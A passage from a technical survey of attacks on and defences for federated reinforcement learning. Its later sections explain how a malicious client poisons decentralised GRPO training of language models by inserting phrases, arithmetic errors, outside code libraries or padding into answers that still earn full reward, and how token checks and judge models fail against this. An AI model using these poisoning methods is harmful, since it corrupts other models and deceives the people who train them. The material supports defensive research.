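If every client is honest, only the last term remains, and doubling the number of clients halves the work. With malicious clients, the first term dominates at high accuracy, and it does not fall as more clients join if the malicious share stays the same. A single client training alone with the best comparable method needs on the order of $1/\xi^{3/2}$ trips. Ignoring constants, the federation's bound is worse than this once $\xi$ is below $\alpha^3$, which is about 0.012 for three malicious clients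 out of 13. The bound is only an upper limit, so joining could still help in practice. If the number of malicious clients stays fixed while the federation grows, their share shrinks and the bound improves.

The guarantee covers nearly all honest clients, so a few could end up with a worse policy. Jordan and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot change or delay messages between honest clients.

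### Averages and counts instead of gradients

If a task has few enough states and actions to list in a table, clients can report what happened after each action instead of sending a gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built two algorithms on this idea in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Both depend on Weighted-Clique, a method for averaging reports from clients that may lie.

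Each client reports an average and the number of observations behind it. The server first cuts the largest claimed counts down to the level of the others, since a malicious client could claim a million observations to increase its influence on the result. It then draws an interval around each average, narrower for larger counts, and finds the largest set of intervals that share a point. The result is the weighted average of the clients' averages in that set.

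Suppose four honest firms report average rewards of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for the main road, each with an interval of ±0.2. If a fifth firm reports −5, its interval overlaps none of the others, and the server ignores it. If it reports 0.75, its interval reaches 0.95 and overlaps all four, so the server includes the report and the average falls from 1.0 to 0.95. More observations narrow the intervals, so a false report must be closer to the honest ones to be included.

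In Byzan-UCBVI, the clients keep exploring as they learn. The server works backwards from the last step of an episode, sending the clients its estimates of the next states' values at each step. For each state and action, the clients reply with the average of reward plus next-state value and the number of times they have tried that action in that state. The server combines these replies and adds a bonus to each estimate to cover its possible error, and the policy picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is large for actions that clients have rarely tried, so they return to a good action that an attacker has made look bad. This addresses the slow recovery in the two-action task, where honest clients almost stopped trying A.

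Clients ask for an update only when one of their counts has doubled, and the server caps the number of requests so that a malicious client cannot flood it. Chen and colleagues prove that with up to about a third of clients malicious, an honest client's average shortfall over $E$ episodes is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nE}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt E}$$

up to logarithms and factors for the size of the task. Four times as many episodes halve the shortfall, but extra clients reduce only the left part.

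Byzan-PEVI learns from fixed logs and cannot try actions to collect more data, so the server subtracts the possible error from each estimate instead of adding it. This steers the policy away from actions with little data. The server trusts an estimate only if more than $2\alpha n$ clients have data on that state and action, which means at least five of ten clients if two are malicious. If fewer than a third of clients are malicious, the learned policy comes close to the performance of any chosen comparison policy as the logs grow, provided that enough clients have recorded the situations the comparison policy would meet. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can make full use of extra records from the few largest clients, because the server cannot verify them.

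These reports reduce privacy somewhat, although Chen and colleagues say that sending summaries instead of raw data preserves it. The summaries are so detailed that if a hospital has given a certain treatment to only one patient in a certain condition, the "average" is that patient's result. In the offline setting, Chen and colleagues also give the server access to the clients' logs, although Byzan-PEVI's calculations require only averages and counts.

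*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies the same approach to Q-learning and raises the tolerated share of malicious clients to anything below half. Each client follows its own fixed exploration policy and gathers a long batch of experience before reporting. The server combines the reports with a trimmed mean and updates its Q-table once per batch. Because the exploration policies are fixed, an attacker who corrupts the table cannot change what honest clients experience next.

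With $T$ observations per client, the largest error in the table is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}nT}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}T}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is how often a client visits its rarest pair of state and action. If that is once in 10,000 steps, the errors are 100 times as large as they would be with $\lambda_{\min}=1$. Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt T$. Ganesh and colleagues had to borrow their lower limit from a simpler optimisation problem and say only that they believe it carries over. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) proves a related guarantee for an algorithm called Robust Fed-Q, against a small share of malicious clients who know everything about the system.

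### Separate policies that vote

Fang and colleagues separate malicious clients from most honest ones by sorting clients into $K$ groups by ID number. Each group trains its own policy with any aggregation rule. To choose an action, the agent takes a majority vote of the $K$ policies. Groups never exchange updates, so a corrupted policy cannot affect the trajectories that honest clients in other groups collect.

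Suppose that in some state, action $x$ has $v_x$ votes and the runner-up $y$ has $v_y$. Each client belongs to one group, so $c$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $c$ groups. In the worst case, every corrupted group switches its vote from $x$ to $y$. That leaves $x$ with at least $v_x-c$ votes and gives $y$ at most $v_y+c$, so each corrupted group can cut the lead by two. Action $x$ still wins if

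$$v_x-c>v_y+c$$

Fang and colleagues break ties in favour of the action with the lower number, so $x$ also wins a tie if it comes before $y$. Together, these conditions give the largest number of malicious clients that cannot change the action:

$$c=\left\lfloor\frac{v_x-v_y-\mathbb 1[y<x]}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[y<x]$ is 1 if $y$ has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

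With five groups and a vote of 4 to 1, the lead is 3 and $c$ is 1 however ties are broken. One corrupted group can change the vote to 3 to 2, which $x$ still wins, but two can change it to 2 to 3, which $y$ wins. An operator sees only the votes after any attack, but can apply the same reasoning in reverse. If the observed vote is 4 to 1 and at most one group is corrupted, $x$ would have won the clean vote too.

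With five groups, even a unanimous vote certifies the result against only two malicious clients. Fang and colleagues tested their ensemble with five groups and 30 clients, nine of them malicious, enough to put at least one in every group. Certifying the result against nine would require a unanimous vote among at least 18 groups, most of which would contain only one or two clients. The ensemble's resistance in those tests therefore depended on the aggregation rules inside the groups, which the certificate does not cover.

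Small groups also learn more slowly. Training in groups of six instead of one federation of 30 would require about 2.9 times as many trips per client, according to FedPG-BR's bound for honest clients. The certificate also applies to one state at a time, so it covers a whole trip only if every vote along the way has a large enough lead. It guarantees only the same action as before the attack, which may not be a good one.

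For continuous actions such as steering angles, exact agreement is unlikely, so the robot uses the geometric median, the action with the smallest total distance to the $K$ proposals. If fewer than $K/2$ clients are malicious, they can move this action by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-c)}{K-2c}$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between a group's clean proposal and the clean median. Suppose five clean policies all steer within 3 degrees of the median. One malicious client can then change the angle by up to 8 degrees, and two can change it by up to 18. This is weaker than the guarantee for discrete actions, because the action can change a little at every step and the errors can add up.

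### Honest clients in unusual environments

FedPG-BR, Res-NHARPG, DecByzPG and Byzan-UCBVI all assume that honest clients train on copies of the same environment. If their environments can differ, a malicious client can send exactly what an honest client in an unusual environment would send.

At the junction, four honest firms sent updates that averaged −1.5, and the fifth sent +1.0. The server should use −1.5 if the fifth firm is cheating, and −1.0, the average of all five, if alleys really are quicker in its district. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so any value the server picks will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of clients differs from the rest by a distance $d$, the unavoidable error is $\alpha d/2$.

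More trips reduce sampling noise but not this error, because $d$ is a real difference between environments. FedPG-BR's threshold also narrows as the batch grows, so with enough trips the server is almost certain to drop the update from the fifth firm, an honest outlier. The server could widen the threshold to keep that firm's update, but a malicious client that imitates the firm would then get through too.

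One way around the problem is to record the district as part of the state, so that all five firms share one larger environment and differ only in which part they see. Maity and Mitra prove a guarantee for clients that each see only part of a common environment, and Byzan-PEVI also works with logs from clients that visited different states. Both need several clients with experience of the same state and action, so that honest reports can outweigh false ones. If only one firm drives in a district, no other firm can confirm its reports.

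Fang and colleagues note that the voting certificate still holds when environments differ, if the limit $c$ covers honest clients that behave like attackers as well as the attackers themselves. But groups that train in different districts are more likely to disagree, and a vote of 3 to 2 is not certified against even one malicious client.

| Defence | Main assumptions | Malicious clients tolerated | Guarantee |
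|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | Identical environments; trusted server with an environment; hard limit on gradient noise | Under half | Gradient close to zero |
| Res-NHARPG | Identical environments; trusted server; every parameter direction affects the policy | Under half | Return close to the best, within the limits of the policy network |
| DecByzPG | Identical environments; reliable messages between all clients | Under a quarter | Gradient close to zero for nearly all honest clients |
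| Byzan-UCBVI | Identical environments; finite states and actions; trusted server | Up to about a third | Average shortfall shrinks towards zero |
| Byzan-PEVI | One environment; finite states and actions; enough clients with relevant logs | Under a third | Return close to that of a comparison policy |
| Maity and Mitra's Q-learning | One environment; finite states and actions; fixed exploration | Under half | Error in the action values shrinks towards zero |
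| Ensemble, discrete actions | Groups train separately | Up to about half the winning action's lead in votes | Same action in that state |
| Ensemble, continuous actions | Groups train separately | Fewer than half the number of groups | Limited change to the action |

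## How defences performed when attacked

The guarantees in the previous section hold only under certain conditions, such as a small enough share of malicious clients. Researchers have tested the defences on simulated tasks, often outside those conditions, and the results depend heavily on the attack. For example, FedPG-BR withstood the attacks its designers describe, but a later attack eliminated most of its return.

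### Attacks that ignore the defence

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR with ten clients, three of them malicious. In one test the malicious clients sent random vectors, and in another they took random actions. In a third, called sign flipping, they computed the correct gradient and sent it multiplied by −2.5. Fan and colleagues compared FedPG-BR with two federations that simply averaged their clients' gradients, one of them with variance reduction. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

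On HalfCheetah, the malicious clients made both federations that used averaging perform worse than a single client training alone. When the malicious clients took random actions, these federations did not learn at all. FedPG-BR did about as well with three malicious clients as with ten honest ones. Fan and colleagues report the same pattern on CartPole and LunarLander.

Sign flipping at this strength is just enough to defeat averaging. If seven honest clients send $g$ and three malicious ones send $-2.5g$, the average is $-0.05g$, so training drifts slowly backwards. But each malicious update is then $3.5\|g\|$ away from the honest ones, so a distance filter can easily separate the two groups when $g$ is large compared with the sampling noise.

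Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG, the version without a server, on CartPole and LunarLander. Three of the 13 clients were malicious, the largest number below the limit of a quarter. They took random actions, sent very large noise, or sent updates chosen to bring the average of all updates close to zero. For the last attack, if the ten honest clients' updates average $g$, each malicious client has to send about $-\tfrac{10}{3}g$.

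In all six combinations of task and attack, DecByzPG did nearly as well as plain averaging did without an attack, and it learned faster than a client training alone. However, the random-action attack barely affected plain averaging on CartPole, so that combination doesn't really test the defence. On LunarLander, the same attack made plain averaging fail, but DecByzPG still learned.

The noise and zero-average attacks were chosen to defeat plain averaging. DecByzPG's results against them show that it removes a weakness of averaging, but not how it would perform against clients who know its aggregation rule.

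### How close these attacks come to false rewards

According to Jordan and colleagues, earlier attacks on FedPG-BR included adding noise to the rewards and flipping their signs at random. They found that on simple tasks such as CartPole, plain averaging often withstands this kind of attack, so they added stronger ones.

A short calculation suggests why. If a client flips the sign of each reward with probability one half, its expected reward and expected gradient are both zero. With three of these clients among 13, the average update shrinks by 23 per cent but keeps its direction. Adding noise with a mean of zero to the rewards leaves the expected update unchanged. Even if the three clients flipped every reward, the average update would be $\tfrac{7}{13}g$, where $g$ is an honest client's expected gradient.

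FedPG-BR's success against sign flipping is also evidence that it can resist one crude kind of reward poisoning. With a baseline of zero, the REINFORCE gradient is proportional to the rewards, so a client that multiplies all its rewards by −2.5 and then follows the agreed procedure sends exactly the sign-flipped gradient, $-2.5g$. This attack requires large changes to the rewards. In a 500-step CartPole episode, every reward would change from 1 to −2.5, a total change of about 78 by Ma and colleagues' measure. For a batch of 16 such episodes, the total is about 313, three times their larger budget.

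In Ma and colleagues' defence, the server test-runs each submitted policy and gives the better ones more weight. This can stop a large manipulation while barely weakening a small one, because the weights depend on how far the scores differ. If the server made the weights proportional to the expected scores after one local step from $p=0.5$ in the two-action task, a single client among ten that swapped the rewards would still have a weight of about 8 per cent instead of 10. If that client also exaggerated the swapped gap 109-fold, its policy would almost never choose A, and its weight would fall to practically zero.

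It also works poorly once the shared policy is bad. At $p=0.01$, a policy scores zero in all ten test episodes about 90 per cent of the time, whether or not its client is honest.

### Attackers who know the filter

Fan and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FedPG-BR. Three malicious clients pool their gradients, estimate the true gradient and the normal spread around it, and send a vector as far from that estimate as the filter might still accept. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse under this attack than with ten honest clients on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah.

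That result offers limited reassurance because the published formula specifies how far to move the update but not in which direction. In a network with thousands of parameters, a randomly chosen direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so moving the update that way does little to reverse learning.

Fang and colleagues designed their Normalized attack to turn the combined update away from the direction it would have without the attack. Once the angle between the two directions exceeds 90 degrees, a small step along the attacked update lowers the expected return. Earlier attacks on robust aggregation tried to move the combined update as far as possible from its unattacked value, which can change its size without changing its direction. If an attack only makes the update longer, the policy may even learn faster.

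The tests used nine malicious clients out of 30. By default, the attacker knew the aggregation rule and every client's update. On CartPole, FedPG-BR's return fell from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. On LunarLander, the median fell from 219.3 to −33.3. Of the five attacks compared, only the Normalized attack substantially damaged FedPG-BR on all three tasks (CartPole, LunarLander and InvertedPendulum).

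An attacker that knew only its own clients' updates and the aggregation rule still reduced FedPG-BR's score on CartPole to 242.6. Attacks that started midway through training also reduced the performance of FedPG-BR, the median and the trimmed mean.

A much simpler attack, random actions, reduced the trimmed mean's return on InvertedPendulum to 152.7, while FedAvg reached the maximum of 1,000 with no attack. Part of this damage may come from the training setup, because InvertedPendulum gives a point for every step and Fang and colleagues used a baseline of zero. In the two-action task, a constant reward without a baseline turned random clients from helpful to harmful.

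The Normalized attack forges updates, and a client that can only falsify rewards could not reproduce most of them. The CartPole policy has just under 400 parameters, but each client ran 16 episodes per round, so with REINFORCE, false rewards can move the policy only along combinations of 16 directions in one step. The fall to 101.4 therefore shows that the filter has a weakness, but not that a client could exploit it by falsifying rewards alone.

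### Why the ensemble survived the same attacks

Splitting the clients into five groups, each training its own policy, almost eliminated the damage. Under the Normalized attack, the ensemble with FedPG-BR inside its groups scored 500 on CartPole, against 101.4 for a single federation. With the trimmed mean, it scored 1,000 on InvertedPendulum under random actions, against 152.7. Fang and colleagues found similar protection with the median, the geometric median, and FLAME, a defence that clusters updates by direction and discards suspicious ones.

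The ensemble held up on CartPole when 40 per cent of the clients were malicious, and when there were three, five or seven groups. It also held up with up to 90 clients. But it remained vulnerable when the groups used FedAvg, so voting alone was not enough. On InvertedPendulum, where the actions are continuous, the ensemble also became vulnerable when Fang and colleagues replaced the geometric median of the five actions with their average or trimmed mean.

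Groups with 30 per cent malicious clients on average did better than one federation with the same share, and chance in the grouping may explain some of the difference. If 30 clients, nine of them malicious, are split at random into five groups of six, on average about two groups will have at most one malicious client and just over one will have three or more, which is enough to defeat a median. The chance that three groups each have three is about 0.6 per cent, so a vote across the groups can rely on the cleaner ones.

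That protection depends on the attacker being unable to choose its clients' groups. Fang and colleagues assign clients to groups by hashing their ID numbers. An attacker who could register many IDs and keep only those that hash to the groups it wants could place three malicious clients in each of three groups, giving it a good chance of controlling the vote.

The tests are also too easy to reveal the ensemble's main drawback, which is that smaller groups need more trips to learn. CartPole and InvertedPendulum have maximum scores that the unattacked policies reach, so the final scores don't show which policies learned more slowly.

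Fang and colleagues repeated some tests with random noise added to the rewards, to imitate differences between clients' environments. Under the Normalized attack, FedPG-BR scored below 100, while the ensemble remained effective. The noise is a mild form of heterogeneity, because if it is drawn anew at each step and averages zero, every honest client still has the same best policy. A harder test would include a district where alleys really are quicker, because the best policy for honest clients there would differ from the best policy elsewhere.

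### V-BSA against robust rules

V-BSA, which concentrates on states where the policy is uncertain, requires less knowledge than the Normalized attack. The attacker sees neither the other clients' updates nor the server's rule. Zheng and Chen used the same attack strength for every defence, with ten malicious clients out of 30. In the ensemble, each of the five groups had six clients, two of them malicious.

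The table gives the average degradation over three runs. Higher numbers mean more damage, and negative numbers mean the attacked policies scored better than the clean ones.

| Task and arrangement | FedAvg | FedPG-BR | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, ensemble | 79.90 | 218.75 | 175.83 | 173.96 |
| LunarLander, single federation | −57.19 | 288.01 | 434.35 | 193.38 |
| Acrobot, ensemble | 120.50 | 194.80 | 151.17 | 323.97 |
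| Acrobot, single federation | 351.17 | 70.63 | 284.87 | 312.97 |
| CartPole, ensemble | 3.00 | 110.63 | 8.80 | 66.40 |
| CartPole, single federation | 1.63 | 114.27 | 42.80 | 5.87 |

FedAvg lost the least in five of the six rows, even though it has no protection against malicious updates. On LunarLander, a single federation using FedAvg was also the only arrangement whose attacked policies averaged above 200, the threshold for success. FedAvg is still not a good defence, because one large forged update would defeat it. It may have lost the least here because V-BSA keeps its updates close in size to honest ones, which limits how much ten clients can shift an average. On LunarLander, the malicious clients also push towards several different actions, and those pushes may partly cancel in a single average. The experiment does not establish whether either explanation is right.

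The return under FedAvg on LunarLander improved in three versions of the task, from 216 to 255 in the first, from 198 to 269 in the second and from 202 to 263 in the third. Zheng and Chen conclude only that the attack did no lasting damage there. Better exploration may explain the improvement, and Jordan and colleagues mention it as a side effect of noisy updates.

The trimmed mean must discard a share of values at each end that is at least as large as the malicious share of clients, and both tests discarded too few. In the single federation it discarded five values at each end, although ten clients were malicious. In each group of six it discarded one at each end, although two were malicious. The results show how it performs when an operator underestimates the number of attackers, which is a realistic mistake, but they provide little evidence of how it performs when set correctly.

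Averages over three runs can also hide large differences. For the CartPole ensemble with the trimmed mean, the return fell by 66.40 on average, but it fell by 184.3 in one version of the task and by 0 and 14.9 in the other two.

The damage also depended on whether the malicious clients all pushed towards the same action. In the CartPole ensemble with FedPG-BR, the average degradation was 110.63 when they did. When the target alternated from group to group, the degradation was 164.9 in one version and zero in the other two, an average of about 55. CartPole has only two actions, so corrupted groups that push in opposite directions can cancel each other's votes.

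### The ensemble's certificate still stands

Splitting the clients into an ensemble of groups helped against V-BSA in only seven of the 12 comparisons with a single federation. With FedPG-BR on Acrobot, the ensemble lost 194.80 points, while the single federation lost 70.63. Zheng and Chen say that V-BSA bypasses voting ensembles. This is true of the ensembles they tested, but it does not refute the certificate that Fang and colleagues proved.

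With five groups, the certificate covers at most two malicious clients. Zheng and Chen used ten malicious clients, two in each group, so the certificate gave no guarantee about their ensemble's vote.

The two experiments also place the malicious clients differently. One assigns clients to groups by hashing, which can leave some groups with almost no malicious clients, while the other puts two malicious clients in every group. This difference may partly explain why the ensemble succeeded against the Normalized attack but failed against V-BSA. Running both attacks with both placements would show how much of the gap it explains.

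When the top two actions tie, the vote has no lead, so the certificate does not cover even one malicious client. In the third version of LunarLander, this happened in 7.9 per cent of decisions in the clean test runs. Under attack, the share of ties rose to 38 per cent, and 98.2 per cent of votes were split.

### Checks that follow clients over time

The defences described so far judge each round separately. V-BSA pushes towards the same actions round after round, so its updates may look normal individually but form a pattern over time. Zheng and Chen tested two checks for such patterns on the LunarLander ensemble with FedPG-BR. Their criteria for success, set in advance, required both the median and the largest degradation over the three versions to stay below 49.7 points, which they give as three standard deviations. For the second check, they also report requiring clean training to keep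 at least 90 per cent of its normal return.

The first check compares the direction of each client's update with the median update of the round. Malicious clients scored 0.586 on average and honest ones 0.215. However, the check rejected only 31.5 to 33 per cent of malicious updates in each round, so about seven of the ten malicious clients still passed.

The second check adds up the evidence against each client over successive rounds. It detected 97.5 to 98.5 per cent of malicious updates but also rejected 22.7 to 31.8 per cent of honest ones. With 20 honest clients, that means losing roughly five or six honest updates per round.

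| Degradation on LunarLander | No check | Direction check | Accumulated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three versions | 148.17 | 89.61 | 38.20 |
| Largest of three versions | 370.59 | 153.59 | 82.26 |

Both checks failed the criteria. The second met the limit for the median but not for the largest degradation, and clean training with this check reached only 88.6 per cent of its normal return. The clean policies average about 229 points on these versions, so the check would lower the return by about 26 points even without an attack. That is more than half the limit of 49.7, which suggests that some of the remaining loss comes from discarding honest clients' work.

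The differences between versions are also noisy. In the second version, degradation was 153.59 with the direction check and 137.48 without it. Zheng and Chen attribute at least part of this gap to variation between training runs, so it is not good evidence that the check increased degradation.

Such checks also require the server to recognise a client from one round to the next, which Fan and colleagues assume it cannot do. An attacker could try to evade the checks by rejoining under a new identity or pausing between attacks.

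Zheng and Chen propose monitoring behaviour directly, by looking for changes in which states clients visit and in how the policy acts when it returns to the same state, but they did not test this. The server would need some access to clients' trajectories, which federated learning is meant to keep private. The monitor might also miss a reward poisoner. If a client follows the global policy for its one local step and falsifies only the rewards, its states and actions in that round are exactly those of an honest client, so the monitor would have to check the rewards as well.

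### Small false rewards and distance filters

None of these tests of FedPG-BR, DecByzPG, the voting ensemble or the two temporal checks used Ma and colleagues' budgeted reward poisoning. The forged updates in these tests are more powerful in principle, but small false rewards present a different problem for a filter because they produce updates that differ little from honest ones.

The two-action task gives a rough idea of what FedPG-BR would do. Suppose ten clients run 64 trips each, one of them is malicious, and every client sends its exact expected gradient. At $p=0.9$, honest clients send 0.09. With a budget of 1, the greedy attack makes A's lead look like 0.12 instead of 1, so the malicious client sends about 0.011. If the server sets $\sigma$ to 1, the bound that covers every policy in this task, the filter accepts any update within about 1.18 of its reference. It therefore keeps the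 malicious update. The combined update is 0.082, the same as under FedAvg, so the attack slows learning by about 9 per cent despite the filter.

A larger manipulation can also pass the filter. If the client swaps the two rewards and multiplies the gap between them by $k$, it sends an update of $-0.09k$, which the filter keeps as long as $k$ is below about 12. Any $k$ above 9 makes the average update negative. With $k=11$, the average is −0.018, so the policy gets worse even though the filter is working as designed.

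The filter limits how far this can go. As $p$ falls towards 0.5, the same exaggeration moves the malicious update further from the honest ones, and the filter rejects it. A client that always stayed just inside the threshold could hold $p$ at about 0.86 but no lower. Under FedAvg, the same client could drive $p$ towards zero. A server that estimated $\sigma$ more tightly would restrict the attacker more, but it would also risk discarding unusual honest updates.

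## Experiments on language models trained across untrusted machines

In the federations described so far, clients usually keep their trajectories private, so nobody else can check the rewards. In some systems for training language models, clients instead exchange trajectories and each client scores them again, so reporting a false reward achieves nothing. A malicious client can still change what the others learn by supplying an answer that earns full reward but also contains unwanted content.

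### How GRPO scores an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a finished answer is a trajectory. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a rule scores each one. For a maths problem, the rule typically gives 1 if the answer has the right format and the final result is correct, and 0 otherwise. GRPO has no critic. It judges each answer against the rest of its group:

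$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If three of 12 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct solution opens with a pointless sentence, training reinforces that sentence along with the arithmetic. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) identify this as the root cause of the weakness. They argue that scoring each step of a solution separately would not remove it, because those scores don't assess every word either.

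### Exchanging answers

In decentralised GRPO, each client has its own copy of the model. It writes answers, sends them to the other clients, scores everything it receives and updates its copy. The clients exchange little data because a few pages of text are much smaller than a gradient. Blagoev and colleagues distinguish a horizontal arrangement, in which every client writes some of the answers to each prompt, from a vertical one, in which each client chooses its own prompts and writes all the answers to them.

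A client that adds unwanted content to a correct answer poisons the trajectory without falsifying its reward. Ma and colleagues measure an attack's budget by counting changes to rewards, so this attack has a budget of zero.

Supplying answers also avoids the slow learning seen in the two-action task, where a policy that rarely tried A learned little about it. The other clients train on a supplied answer as if their own model had written it, even if that model was very unlikely to do so. The gradient for a token of low probability $p$ is then $1-p$ instead of $p(1-p)$, so a poisoned answer acts much like a false label.

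### The effect of a poisoned share

Suppose a share $q$ of the answers in a group is poisoned and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The advantage of each poisoned answer, and their combined push on the model, are

$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad qA=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The combined push is largest when half the answers in the group are poisoned ($q=0.5$), where it is 0.5. Poisoning a fifth of the answers gives a push of 0.4, which is 80 per cent of the maximum. A single poisoned answer among 12 still gives 55 per cent, because the rarer a success is, the larger its advantage. If every answer is poisoned, all the rewards are equal and the push is zero.

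Honest answers that also earn reward weaken the attack. If a share $h$ of them is correct, the mean reward rises to $\mu=q+(1-q)h$, and the combined push of the poisoned answers becomes

$$q\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}}=q\sqrt{\frac{(1-q)(1-h)}{q+(1-q)h}}$$

| Honest answers that earn reward | Push, one fifth poisoned | Push, half poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
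| All | 0 | 0 |

The poisoned share that gives the attacker the strongest push also rises. When half of the honest answers are correct, the push peaks at 0.30 with 62 per cent of the group poisoned, and poisoning a fifth of the group gives only 54 per cent of that peak. Blagoev and colleagues instead drew the honest rewards from a bell curve, and they describe the effect as still strong when those rewards average 0.4. With rewards of 0 or 1 and the same average, the formula gives a push of 0.19 when a fifth of the group is poisoned, a little under half of its original strength.

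Honest answers dilute the attack but do not necessarily undo it. If an unwanted phrase does not affect the score, honest answers on average push the model neither towards the phrase nor away from it, while poisoned answers always push it towards the phrase. The attacker's main constraint is time, because the advantages shrink as the honest clients get better at the task.

### Four kinds of unwanted content

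Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four clients, one of them malicious, so a quarter of the answers came from the attacker. The clients trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, or on maths questions that the model had to answer with a Python program. Each round used 32 prompts with 12 answers each. Training lasted 100 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs.

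The attacker tried to teach the honest clients' models to insert an irrelevant phrase, make a particular arithmetic mistake, import an outsider's code library, or write needlessly long solutions. Success is the share of honest clients' answers that contain the unwanted content or, for the last attack, the length of those answers. The table includes two defences, a token check and a judge model.

| Unwanted content | Arrangement | Without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
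|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | Nearly 100% within 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Arithmetic mistake | Vertical | About 90% | Not stopped | Succeeded until round 50, then faded |
| Outside code library | Horizontal | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needless length | Vertical | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The library attack scored lowest partly because the models often solved problems without needing any of the library's operations. In the arithmetic attack, some of the remaining answers got the sum wrong in a way the attacker had not intended, and Blagoev and colleagues counted these as failures.

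The attacks were sometimes visible in the scores. Honest clients' rewards dropped significantly under the library attack and slightly under the phrase attack. After the arithmetic attack, the models did much worse on new questions involving the affected sum, although the attacker's own answers had earned full reward. A client that tracked its accuracy by question type might notice this drop, but an average over all questions could hide it.

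When very few answers were malicious, the phrase attack failed in the horizontal arrangement, while the arithmetic attack lost little of its strength in the vertical one. Blagoev and colleagues conclude that the vertical arrangement is easier to attack at low participation. The formula supports this, because a vertical attacker's groups contain no honest answers to dilute the attack's effect. However, the experiment used a different type of attack in each arrangement, so it cannot show how much the arrangement matters.

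The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delay to the honest answers being better. The needless-length attack was the exception and did more damage, perhaps because larger models can sustain longer reasoning. These models are still very small, and the experiments don't establish how quickly a much larger one would learn the same content.

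Two simple precautions gave little protection. A penalty for moving away from the original model barely slowed the phrase attack and made honest training worse. Withholding the correct answers from clients left the phrase and length attacks about as effective as before, because the attacker could estimate those answers by taking the model's most common one.

### Checking the answers themselves

Because the clients exchange full answers, they can inspect the text as well as score it. Correct answers are rare early in training, so a test that rejects answers with unusual rewards would discard them.

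The token check tests whether the shared model could plausibly have written the answer. Honest clients in the experiment chose each token from the 50 that their model rated most likely, so a receiving client rejects any answer with a token outside that list. This takes one pass through the model and catches a phrase that the model would never have produced. It misses the arithmetic mistake because a wrong digit is often among the 50 most likely tokens. It also misses the needlessly long answers because the attacker obtained them from the model itself. The check requires all clients to hold the same model. If they also published their random seeds and their hardware gave identical results, a client could regenerate every answer exactly, but Blagoev and colleagues did not test this.

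The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge, which checks each answer for errors and irrelevant content. Answers the judge rejects get a reward of zero. Blagoev and colleagues measured how often several versions of the judge accepted poisoned answers and correct reference solutions from the maths dataset.

| Judge | Accepts arithmetic mistake | Accepts irrelevant phrase | Accepts honest solution |
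|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, explains its criticism first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14B, gives only a verdict | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7B, explains its criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32B, explains its criticism first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge that explained its criticism caught almost all of the poisoned answers but rejected a quarter of the honest ones. That is five times the rate of the same model without the explanation, though Blagoev and colleagues call the increase slight. The 32-billion-parameter judge rejected far fewer honest answers but often missed the irrelevant phrase, so the larger judge was not consistently safer.

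A judge doesn't have to catch every poisoned answer to stop the phrase from spreading. The net push on the poisoned answers in a group is proportional to their average reward minus the group's average reward, so it turns negative when the judge passes them at a rate below the group's average. If a quarter of the answers carry the phrase, then at the rates in the table, the phrase can keep spreading under the 14B judge until honest clients solve about 5 per cent of the problems. Under the 32B judge, it can keep spreading until they solve nearly 40 per cent.

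Blagoev and colleagues also used the model being trained as the judge. It ended up accepting every answer, because training rewarded it only for solving problems, not for spotting malicious solutions. They did not test answers written to fool the judge, and they acknowledge that such attacks might work. They recommend a task-specific length limit to counter needlessly long answers.

### When the reward is a private judgement

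These checks require a task whose result a program can verify. Many qualities of an answer, such as politeness or good judgement, cannot be verified this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained to earn a high predicted reward.

Federated versions of RLHF keep clients' preference comparisons private. In *FedRLHF* (2024), clients exchange model updates instead of their feedback. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) has clients train a shared selector that chooses between two answers, and the language model then learns from the selector's choices. Poisoning the selector would corrupt the reward for all later training, even if every client followed the procedure from then on.

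Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it increases the margin

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

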